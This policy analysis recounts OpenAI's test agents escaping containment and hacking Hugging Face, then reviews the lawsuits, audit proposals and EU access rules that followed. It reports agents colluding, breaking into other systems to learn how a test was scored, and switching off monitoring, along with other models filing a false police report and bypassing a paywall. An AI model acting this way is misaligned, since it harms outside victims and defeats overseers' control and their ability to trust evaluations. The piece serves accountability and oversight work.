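When the Midas Project complained in February 2026 that OpenAI lacked safeguards against misaligned models, it could point to conflicting documents but not to any damage done by a model. In July, OpenAI was testing agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) in an environment that was supposed to be closed off from the internet. Hundreds of them got out and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Over the next four months, Hugging Face, two watchdogs, a few invited researchers, several states and four non-profits tried to establish what had happened or whether OpenAI was to blame.

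### From July to November

Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI did. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents attacked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Hugging Face could detect the break-in without access to OpenAI's records because it happened on Hugging Face's own servers, but it could not see what OpenAI had asked the agents to do or why nobody had stopped them.

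OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible for the attack (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The table shows what became public after that and how.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | That an attack had taken place |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its announcement | Whose agents had done it |
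| 25 July | Encode and the Midas Project question OpenAI's risk rating | That OpenAI would not say whether the models were Critical |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish reports | How the agents had worked together |
| 23 September | The press reports on other targets | That OpenAI's agents had tried to breach four more |
| 12 November | Four non-profits sue five AI developers | Little that was new |
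| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | That OpenAI had counted more than 80 losses of control |

OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The press did not report this until 23 September. California alleges that in the weeks before the July attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. The Australian case fits that allegation, although its date doesn't show when OpenAI found out.

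OpenAI did start to publish more. On 16 September it released a framework for disclosing such incidents and promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*.

### Were the models Critical?

The watchdogs quickly checked the attack against OpenAI's published policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of any model that reached Critical, the framework's highest danger level, until the company had specified adequate safeguards. Fortune reported on 25 July that two models had taken part in the attack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released and rated High in cybersecurity. The other was a more capable, unreleased model.

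A model qualifies as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" across many well-defended systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it met the definition. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project agreed that this was the plain reading, because the agents had worked independently for days and tried several lines of attack.

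Johnston also saw how OpenAI might dispute it. Nobody outside the company knew whether the flaws the agents had used were severe enough to satisfy the words "all severity levels". OpenAI could also argue that one victim is not "many" systems. Both objections apply only to the first definition. The second requires just one target, and the agents had chosen Hugging Face without anyone telling them to attack it. Under that definition, OpenAI would have to argue that the target was not well defended or that the strategy was not really new, and outsiders had too little information to judge either point.

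OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the rating. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report once the company finished its review. In September OpenAI rated a later release, GPT-6 Astra, Critical in cybersecurity, but that does not show what rating the models in the July attack deserved.

The attack also revived the argument from February, when OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need the safeguards against misalignment because it had not shown long-range autonomy. Agents that attack another company for two and a half days without instructions plainly have considerable long-range autonomy, so the rule seems to cover the July models even on OpenAI's own reading. OpenAI's best remaining defence is that the rule applies to "large-scale internal deployment", and that a test is not a deployment. That reading is possible, but it is a poor way to run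 a safety policy when hundreds of agents are working at once. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important.

Five months before the attack, the watchdogs had identified a weak point using only published documents. They could not have known that the agents would escape, and the attack doesn't prove that their reading of the February rule was right. GPT-5.3-Codex was a different model and may never have done anything similar.

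### What the invited researchers found

Only someone with the agents' records could explain what they had been doing. On 26 August, METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how a test was scored, whereas Fortune had reported in July that they broke in to steal the test's answers.

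That difference matters for preventing another attack. If the agents broke in only to get the answers, OpenAI might solve the problem by storing the answers somewhere safer. But agents that will break into another company to find out how they are being marked could do the same in a test with no answer key. Hugging Face could not have learned the agents' purpose from its own servers, and neither could a watchdog reading policies.

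OpenAI decided who received this access and on what terms. The three researchers who examined the attack had only six days on site, and the two who separately reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system had to let the company redact what the public saw.

The researchers could therefore describe the records they saw, but could not be sure whether anything was missing. They also had only a short time to examine one attack and one monitoring system. Even an excellent investigation of that attack might not show how many others had occurred.

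OpenAI has since used this work in its defence. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the company had "commissioned" and published an independent report, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). METR's findings can still be right even though OpenAI commissioned the report, and several of them are embarrassing for OpenAI. But a company can point to an independent report as a sign of openness even if the reviewers couldn't check everything they wanted to.

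### More than 80 losses of control

State officials can demand records without accepting a company's terms, but they began with little more information than the public had. In August a group of attorneys general asked OpenAI for more transparency. The experimental model involved had escaped from a test, which is the main reason the case is so worrying. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, instead described it as an experimental model that OpenAI had "released" in July.

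Alabama went further and announced a subpoena on 24 August, two days before the technical reports appeared (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The published subpoena (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) relies on the state's consumer-protection law, which lets investigators demand documents before filing a lawsuit.

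California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served his own subpoena at the end of the month, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Some reports date the subpoena to October, probably because Bonta revealed it on Thursday 1 October, the day mentioned in Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. Pusateri said at the time that OpenAI looked forward to continuing to work with the office.

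Bonta sued less than seven weeks later. According to his complaint, OpenAI had "recently admitted" to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint's introduction does not explain whether OpenAI gave this figure in response to the subpoena or in another exchange with the state's lawyers. NPR reported that the figure was higher than any OpenAI had disclosed publicly, and higher than the number of incidents that outside researchers had found on their own.

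Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and his office referred to "at least 80" cyber incidents. But the complaint describes losses of control, and International Business Times UK points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been as serious as the Hugging Face attack, while in others an agent may just have opened a website it was supposed to leave alone. The total also depends on what a company counts. In their lawsuit, the non-profits cite press reports that several developers were investigating "thousands" of cyberattacks and similar events, so OpenAI's number could be well above 80 under a broader definition.

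The public also doesn't know how many tests OpenAI ran. Eighty failures in 1,000 tests would be alarming, while 80 in ten million would suggest escapes were rare, though one bad escape could still do great damage. Tesla left the same kind of total out of its crash reports.

California had little other evidence. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to people outside the company. These described some of the incidents only in general terms. The state alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and calls this obstruction. Bonta's office told the Los Angeles Times that the company had not answered its "detailed questions" (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*).

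OpenAI gave METR's researchers inside access, so they learned a great deal about one attack. California learned that there had been dozens of other incidents but very little about any of them. A company can respond to a subpoena by negotiating, objecting or sending as little as it thinks a court will accept. The lawsuit gives the state stronger tools, because both sides can normally demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can punish a party that refuses.

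The state is also trying to hear from OpenAI's staff directly. It accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, and Bonta has asked anyone with relevant information to contact his office. An employee who knows what happened in a particular test could tell the state which records to ask for.

### California's two claims

Bonta's lawsuit was the first by a state specifically over these attacks, according to Mint. Its two claims rely on older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53, which deals directly with AI safety policies.

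California's Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The state argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising close monitoring and secure test environments, and that it broke its internal policies. The state relies heavily on what OpenAI has published. In early October, for instance, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press.

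This looks like the stronger of the two claims, because a court can compare OpenAI's promises about monitoring with its later admissions without deciding how dangerous AI is in general. Much will depend on the exact wording of those promises. OpenAI will find it very hard to explain the attack if it told the public that somebody was constantly watching its tests, but if it promised only "robust" monitoring, its lawyers can argue about what that means.

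The nuisance claim covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. OpenAI can object that its agents are known to have broken into only a small number of systems. California replies that anything connected to the internet could be at risk next time, and that this danger outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. It wants a judge to order changes before there are more victims. That is a sensible use of a court order, but the judge would have to predict what future models will do. The state's case would be easier to make if it could show what happened in the other 80 or so incidents.

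The penalties are modest. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and names two OpenAI organisations. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, the total would be about $400,000:

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

A court could count violations differently, such as by the number of people a misleading statement reached, which could make the total far larger. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices challenged in the suit. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than the fines.

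Pusateri told NPR that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the big AI developers have found. He said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and told the affected organisations, and would keep sharing information with Bonta's office.

He was right that other developers have had the same trouble. NPR notes that Anthropic and Meta have both said their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. This helps OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it also helps California, which has to persuade a court that the attack was foreseeable. It doesn't affect whether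 OpenAI told the truth about its own monitoring.

According to TRT Haber's *California, Hugging Face saldırısı nedeniyle OpenAI'a dava açtı*, Calvin said the lawsuit confirmed what Encode had long been warning about. That conclusion is premature, since the state has so far only made allegations. But the public evidence that OpenAI lost control of its agents is strong, because most of it comes from OpenAI.

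OpenAI published technical reports and a disclosure framework, and the state then quoted its disclosures in a lawsuit. Other developers' lawyers may conclude that publishing less is safer. Regulators can counter this incentive only if staying silent is worse for a company than disclosing, which is one reason the dispute over the subpoenas matters beyond this case.

### Four non-profits against five developers

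Four days before California sued, four non-profits filed a broader case in the same court. Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Public Citizen is a long-established consumer group, and the Heat Initiative had helped test Character.AI's chatbots the year before. The groups want to stop the development of advanced AI systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026).

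The groups argue that the companies are violating the Unfair Competition Law by continuing to build systems that they know don't reliably do what they are told, and that they have no dependable way to control. The groups also say that these systems are already getting into other people's computers illegally, and that the harm will grow as the systems become more capable.

The groups suing the developers largely accept what the companies say about danger, and dispute only their ability to prevent a catastrophe. After summarising the companies' warnings, the groups write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." Most earlier challengers had disputed a company's claim that its product was safe.

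The groups had no subpoena and no invitation from the companies, so they based the opening of their case on interviews, company papers and news reports. They quote Sam Altman, who said in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and that there would be great companies in the meantime, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. They also quote Elon Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

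Such statements are good evidence that the companies knew about the risks, and an executive who has made them can't easily tell a court that nobody foresaw the danger. The statements are much weaker evidence that the danger is real. Altman was speaking more than ten years ago, at least half in jest, and Amodei's 25 per cent is a personal guess. Executives may also have reasons to exaggerate, because calling a technology powerful enough to end the world can attract investors.

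The groups' most useful document may be the registration statement for Anthropic's planned sale of shares. In an amendment on 10 November, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. Companies tend to list every conceivable risk in these filings, partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits. But they can be liable for misleading investors, so their lawyers check the wording far more carefully than they would an interview or a tweet.

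The incidents are better evidence that something is already going wrong, though they vary a lot in severity. The groups open with the attack on Hugging Face and then give four more examples. OpenAI's agents tried to hack a university's digital library in New Mexico and got into an Australian government health care database. One Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and another got around a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia, which is far from causing a catastrophe. None of the five examples involves Google, Meta or SpaceX, and a court will want evidence about each company before it restricts that company's work.

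### Who is allowed to sue

The non-profits must first show that they have a right to sue. Bonta can enforce the Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public, but since California's voters tightened the law in 2004, a private party can sue under it only if it lost money or property because of the practice it is challenging.

An organisation can meet this test by showing that it had to divert its own resources. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court ruled that the time a doctors' group's staff had spent responding to an insurer's policy, at least 200 hours, could count as a loss. Money spent on the lawsuit does not count. To use this route, the four non-profits need to show that the developers' conduct forced them to spend resources on something else, such as protecting their own computers or advising members about attacks by AI agents. Their opponents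 will probably reply that campaigning against AI companies is an advocacy group's normal work. The Heat Initiative might have particular trouble, because its earlier work on AI concerned chatbots that talk to children, which has little to do with agents escaping from tests.

If the groups get past this stage, they have to persuade a judge to grant an extraordinary order. California courts can decline to use the Unfair Competition Law to settle complex economic policy questions that they think belong to lawmakers. The companies can point out that the legislature has already considered catastrophic risk and that, in SB 53, it chose to require safety policies and reports rather than ban development. A judge would also need to say exactly which work had to stop, and "advanced AI" is too vague for that. The federal government might also intervene, as it did when it told a court in Mississippi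 that xAI's turbines were a matter of national security.

The groups' hardest problem may be that they are asking for more than their evidence supports. The incidents show that agents can escape from poorly secured tests, which a court could address by ordering better isolation and monitoring. To justify halting development altogether, the groups need the judge to accept their forecast of what more capable systems will do. That forecast is harder to prove than a past break-in, although many experts share their fears.

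California's request is easier to grant because the state wants OpenAI to test its models safely rather than stop making them. The state also has the count of more than 80 incidents and a better chance of getting the records behind it. If those records became public, they would help the non-profits too, at least against OpenAI. But OpenAI could ask the court to seal them, as it did with Adam Raine's conversations, and would have a fair argument for hiding technical details that another attacker could copy.

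On 22 November Bonta wrote in his newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. No court had then ruled on his lawsuit or the non-profits' case.

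## Which forms of access made scrutiny effective

The table compares the main disputes. Times run from the first challenge or request to the main finding unless noted otherwise. The last column lists later events, some of which the outsiders did not cause.

| Case | Claim in dispute | Evidence used | What it established | Time taken | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS drug trials | Method: only strict trials work | Trial protocols, patients' experience | Broader entry rules can give valid results | About 2 years | Wider entry, earlier access to drugs |
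| Woburn wells | Outcome: effect of the water on health | Survey, medical records, water model | A link with leukaemia, but not proof | 18 years | One company settled; the wells had already closed |
| Memphis turbines | Factual: only 15 were running | Thermal images | 33 were hot | Weeks | A permit for 15; xAI removed 20 |
| Tamiflu | Outcome: fewer complications | Study reports from the regulator and the maker | Weaker evidence than Roche had claimed | Nearly 5 years | The European regulator began publishing reports |
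| Study 329 | Outcome: paroxetine was safe for teenagers | Reports released after a state lawsuit, patient forms | More harm than the 2001 article reported | 14 years after the article | A journal warning in 2025 |
| COMPAS | Outcome: risk scores were fair to black defendants | County records | Two measures of fairness conflict | 2 to 3 years after the scores | Courts kept using it |
| Face analysis | Outcome: accuracy, mostly implied | Public interface | Far more errors on darker-skinned women | Under a year | Lower error rates |
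| Autosteer | Outcome: 40 per cent fewer crashes | Data released after a lawsuit | The figure was unsound | 2 years | NHTSA said it would review the analysis |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Factual: Tesla did not have the crash data | The car's own computer | Tesla had received the data | 5 years | A $243 million verdict, under appeal |
| Epic Sepsis Model | Outcome: accurate warnings | Hospital records | The first version missed two-thirds of cases | About 2 years after the hospital stays | A better version |
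| Chatbots and teenagers | Safeguard: protection for under-18s | Test accounts | Repeated failures, but not how common they are | Hours of testing | Character.AI restricted under-18s |
| Adam Raine | Safeguard: safe replies in a crisis | The family's chat logs | What ChatGPT wrote, not what caused his death | 4 months to a lawsuit | OpenAI admitted a weakness in long chats |
| OpenAI's policies | Compliance: it followed its framework | Published documents | An apparent contradiction | 5 days | No known penalty |
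| Hugging Face attack | Safeguard: tests were contained | Hugging Face's servers, invited access, subpoenas | More than 80 losses of control | 4 months | Deeper access for assessors; lawsuits pending |

### Three meanings of "effective"

Scrutiny can be effective by refuting or confirming a safety claim, by making the developer or a regulator respond, or by reducing harm.

Outsiders almost completely settled the facts about the Memphis turbines, the missing Tesla file and the errors in face analysis. The Autosteer and Michigan studies undermined specific figures but did not settle whether the software made anyone safer. The evidence on Woburn, Tamiflu and OpenAI's February policy dispute left room for reasonable disagreement.

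Most challengers got some response, but stronger evidence did not reliably lead to a stronger response. The statistics firm's analysis of Tesla's Autosteer used the government's own data and led to no known correction. Character.AI restricted users under 18 soon after a much weaker test, but it was also facing lawsuits from several families, and the statistics firm could not put comparable pressure on Tesla.

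The evidence that harm fell is much weaker. When researchers repeated their face-analysis audits, they measured fewer errors, but nobody measured whether fewer people suffered from those errors. In Memphis, xAI removed 20 turbines, but by October 2026 it had 69 at its other site across the state line, so some of the pollution may have moved there. The best case for a reduction in harm is probably in South Africa, where activists won a court case about nevirapine, a drug that doctors already knew protected newborns from HIV. That dispute was about government policy, though, and the activists did not need private data to win it.

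### Why famous cases mislead

These cases are a biased sample. Journalists and academics write about outsiders who found something, while a researcher who waits three years for data and then gives up usually leaves no record. The success rate in the table is therefore a poor guide to the next outsider's chances.

Woburn is famous partly because its cancer cluster investigation got much further than most. Failed investigations are rarely counted, but in 2012 Michael Goodman and colleagues reviewed 428 investigations by American state and federal agencies, covering 567 suspected excesses of particular cancers. The agencies confirmed an increase in 72 of them (13 per cent), linked three to a suspected exposure, and found a clear cause for only one.

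There is no similar count for AI. Nobody knows how many people tested a chatbot, found nothing alarming and didn't publish, or how many never tested one because the terms of service forbade it. The public record can also omit successes, because a company may quietly fix a fault after a private complaint.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

Published documents worked best for testing compliance. The Midas Project needed only two OpenAI documents and five days to find an apparent contradiction, and xAI's numerical limit on dishonesty was even easier to check. Interfaces worked well for testing claims about safeguards and performance on a well-defined task.

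To work out how often harm occurred, outsiders needed records like the Michigan hospital's, which covered patients with and without sepsis. The Raines had only one boy's conversations, and California had a count of failures without the number of tests, so neither could calculate a rate.

Capability claims were the hardest to check from outside. Outsiders could dispute OpenAI's view that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but they could not examine the expert opinions behind it. They learned what OpenAI's later models could do from a days-long attack on another company by hundreds of agents.

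How quickly outsiders could check a claim depended largely on whether they needed anyone's permission. Photographing turbines, testing face analysis systems and comparing policies took days to months, whereas the disputes over Tamiflu and Autosteer took years because someone else controlled the data. Delay matters more for AI than for drugs because developers replace their models so quickly. If someone had requested OpenAI's data on GPT-5.3-Codex the day it was released, and waited as long as the firm that requested the Autosteer data, they would get an answer in November 2027. By September 2026, OpenAI had already released at least three newer generations.

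### COMPAS and the choice of measure

Getting the data doesn't guarantee agreement. The company Northpointe sold American courts a program called COMPAS, which scored defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they were to reoffend. In May 2016 Julia Angwin and colleagues at the non-profit news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an analysis of the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They had obtained the scores through a public-records request and checked which of those people faced new charges within two years.

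ProPublica treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of higher risk. Among people who did not reoffend, it found that COMPAS had wrongly labelled black defendants higher risk at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe replied in July that ProPublica should have started with the people labelled higher risk and measured how many did not reoffend, because a judge sees the score and does not know who will reoffend. On that measure, the error rates were similar, though slightly higher for white defendants. Both sets of error rates can be calculated from ProPublica's counts.

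| Error | Who preferred this measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of those who did not reoffend, labelled higher risk | ProPublica | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Of those who reoffended, labelled low risk | ProPublica | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Of those labelled higher risk, did not reoffend | Northpointe | 37% | 41% |
| Of those labelled low risk, reoffended | Northpointe | 35% | 29% |

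Both sides had their sums right. The results conflict because 51 per cent of the black defendants and 39 per cent of the white ones faced new charges. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, s the share of reoffenders whom the program labels higher risk, and v the share of higher-risk labels that prove correct. The correctly labelled reoffenders make up a fraction sp of the group, so the wrongly labelled people make up sp(1 − v)/v. Dividing by the share who don't reoffend gives ProPublica's error rate, f:

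f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × s

In 2017 Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect program can't have both the same error rates and the same share of correct higher-risk labels in each group. If COMPAS caught 60 per cent of reoffenders among both black and white defendants, and 60 per cent of its higher-risk labels were correct for both, it would still wrongly label about 42 per cent of the black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 26 per cent of the white ones.

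More data could not have settled which measure mattered. There is good reason for a defendant who would not have reoffended to care about ProPublica's, since a wrong label might keep him in jail, and for a judge who wants a score of 7 to mean the same thing for everyone to prefer Northpointe's. Neither measure corrects for unequal policing, so if the police are quicker to arrest black people for the same behaviour, the 51 per cent figure is too high.

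Because ProPublica shared its data, others could check its work. In 2019 the economist Matias Barenstein found a processing mistake that had inflated the overall reoffending rate by about 24 per cent. The mistake hardly changed the error rates that ProPublica had emphasised, but it did affect those that Northpointe had emphasised.

The two Tamiflu teams similarly disagreed about which patients to count, and Epic and the Michigan researchers disagreed about what counted as sepsis. Agreeing on the measure before anyone sees the results would prevent some of these disputes, and Brundage and colleagues recommend doing so for AI audits.

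### Four levels of audit

An audit gives independent specialists access to private evidence and lets them publish a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues describe four "AI Assurance Levels", which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust. The cost figures are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Length | Main access | What it could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an interface, filters on or off, some internal documents | Hidden abilities, gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
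| 2 | Months | Some model internals, samples of training logs, decision records, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | Full access to models, training data and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Sophisticated deception or tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | All of this, plus checks on hardware and surprise inspections by several teams | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

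In January 2026 they recommended the first level for every frontier developer and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They thought the third was at least very difficult and the fourth not yet feasible.

The difference between the first two levels would have mattered in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. A first-level auditor could have tested the model but would have had to accept much of what OpenAI said about its internal review. A second-level auditor could have rerun some of OpenAI's tests, read the record of the decision and interviewed the experts who judged that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

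Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine whole companies, because an audit of one safe product can miss problems elsewhere in the company. For example, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, so an audit that covered only OpenAI's public products would not have examined it.

Under the proposal, an advocacy group would get a published summary stating what the auditor examined, how much confidence to place in the result and what the company refused to show. That would be much better than a system card that mentions "external testing" without explaining it. The full report would go to the company's leaders and sometimes to regulators. Advocacy groups and injured people would not gain the right to demand an audit.

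### Auditing weak rules

Gallagher accepts that companies shouldn't judge themselves, but objects that even an honest auditor can only confirm that a company followed rules it wrote itself. Anthropic would probably pass an audit against the thin framework it wrote for SB 53. She prefers the model used in financial accounting, in which an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. She also cites Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's proposal that the government set the goals and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways of meeting them.

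Brundage and colleagues partly avoid the objection, because the auditors they propose would also judge companies against the law and the industry's best practice. But they concede that no widely accepted, detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI exist yet. Until such criteria exist, an auditor who calls a company's practices inadequate is giving an expert opinion that the company can dispute.

Writing the standards now also has risks. According to Gallagher, Dean Ball, a policy writer and one of Brundage's co-authors, thinks the technology is changing too fast for legislators to set good rules. The speed of change is a strong reason to keep detailed test methods out of a statute, but it matters much less for a requirement that a company publish a clear threshold and keep to it.

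### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies have begun to let outside evaluators work inside them under negotiated terms. OpenAI did so with four groups in November 2026, a month after Anthropic announced a similar arrangement with METR. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

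Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company as saying that METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

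METR's record gives some reason to think that evaluators will criticise the developers that invite them. It had already reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger of AI automating research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model, which METR considered little evidence about overall risk because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed. Outsiders could have suspected this from the published report, but readers can give METR's judgement more weight because it had seen further evidence.

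METR's access gives advocacy groups a better-informed critic to quote, but it helps affected people much less. Because customer data are off limits, METR could not use this access to find out how often Claude fails users in a mental-health crisis, which is what the parents suing OpenAI want to know about ChatGPT.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six AI companies signed a one-page agreement that made outside evaluation part of a voluntary national policy. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company promises to run monitoring meant to stop its models from hacking into other systems, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for all of this.

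Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord does not name a common auditor or a standard method of testing. The companies will instead meet regularly to agree on standards, so Gallagher's objection applies to the accord as well. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), whose summary includes the question of who audits the auditors, the head of an assessment firm complains of a "giant loophole" in the deal. The question is fair, although her firm sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules about who may carry them out.

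Nobody outside the companies can enforce the accord. Campaigners can compare the companies' later conduct with their public promises, and a state attorney general might cite a broken promise as evidence of deception. Campaigners may also be able to give their views to a new federal task force, which will consult consumers and public interest groups, among others, and report within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The president made the announcement on 4 October, so the report is due around the start of February 2027.

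### State audit laws

A legal duty to undergo audits would at least stop a company from refusing one. In 2025 Bommasani and colleagues noted that legislators in Illinois and New York were considering annual third-party audits of frontier developers. Illinois's audit requirement starts in 2028. Advocacy groups will benefit if the auditors publish enough detail for them to dispute the findings, but a bare statement that the company passed would mostly help the company. An audit requirement also doesn't by itself give an injured user access to evidence.

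California's Assembly Bill 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed a more modest measure, a registry of AI auditors. Auditors would enrol with a state agency, and the public could report their misconduct. This would give affected people a formal way to complain, which few of the other proposals do. But the complaints would be about auditors, and the registry itself would not give anyone the right to see a developer's records.

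### European powers and Article 40

The European Commission can enforce the AI Act against makers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. It doesn't need a company's invitation to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model through an interface or to its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

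Outsiders benefit mainly if the European Commission chooses to act. Companies that build products on a model have an explicit right to complain to the Commission about its developer. Other people can complain to national authorities, which deal mostly with finished AI products. An advocacy group's best route may be to take its evidence to the EU AI Act's independent scientific panel, which can formally alert the Commission to a dangerous model. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the EU's voluntary code also asks developers of the riskiest models to give external evaluators access free of charge, which helps groups that can run tests but can't afford many.

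Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act goes further and gives outsiders a legal route to a company's internal data. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply to a national regulator for data to study systemic risks, such as harm to children. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The company can object that disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides.

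Facebook decided alone to close the accounts of the New York University researchers in 2021. Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that wants to refuse a vetted researcher's data request has to persuade a regulator. The article also requires platforms to let qualifying researchers, including those at non-profits, study data that is already public. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this kind of research.

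An advocacy group can use Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act if it does genuine research and meets the conditions. A parent can't apply for internal data herself, but she could take her concerns to a university that can. The main limitation is that the law covers a chatbot only if it is part of a service the Commission has designated as a very large platform or search engine. A similar rule for AI developers could let vetted researchers measure how often chatbots give dangerous replies, without waiting for a lawsuit or an invitation from the developer.

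### Security, privacy and false alarms

Some information would be dangerous to publish. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that details of a company's safeguards could help attackers, or even a misaligned model, get round them. Competitors could also learn about a company's research plans from how it divides its computing power. If one company revealed that it was devoting far more of it to automating its own research, others might hurry to do the same.

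Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage most of these risks by publishing summaries, delaying sensitive details and giving the rest to regulators or trusted evaluators. That is reasonable, but every additional organisation with access is another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public AI models and later probed its systems. METR believed they had not reached any sensitive information. Evaluators who hold far more valuable secrets will need much better security than most small non-profits can afford.

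Companies can also easily exaggerate the need for secrecy, as outsiders found when they read the Tamiflu reports and the Autosteer data. Someone other than the company should therefore decide whether a redaction is justified. The European Medicines Agency does this for drug trials, but METR can only object publicly to Anthropic's redactions.

Privacy is a stronger objection when the records are conversations. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and removing names may not hide the identity of someone who has described her family, job and illness over several months. But researchers often need only a rate, which they could calculate on the company's premises without the company releasing any transcripts.

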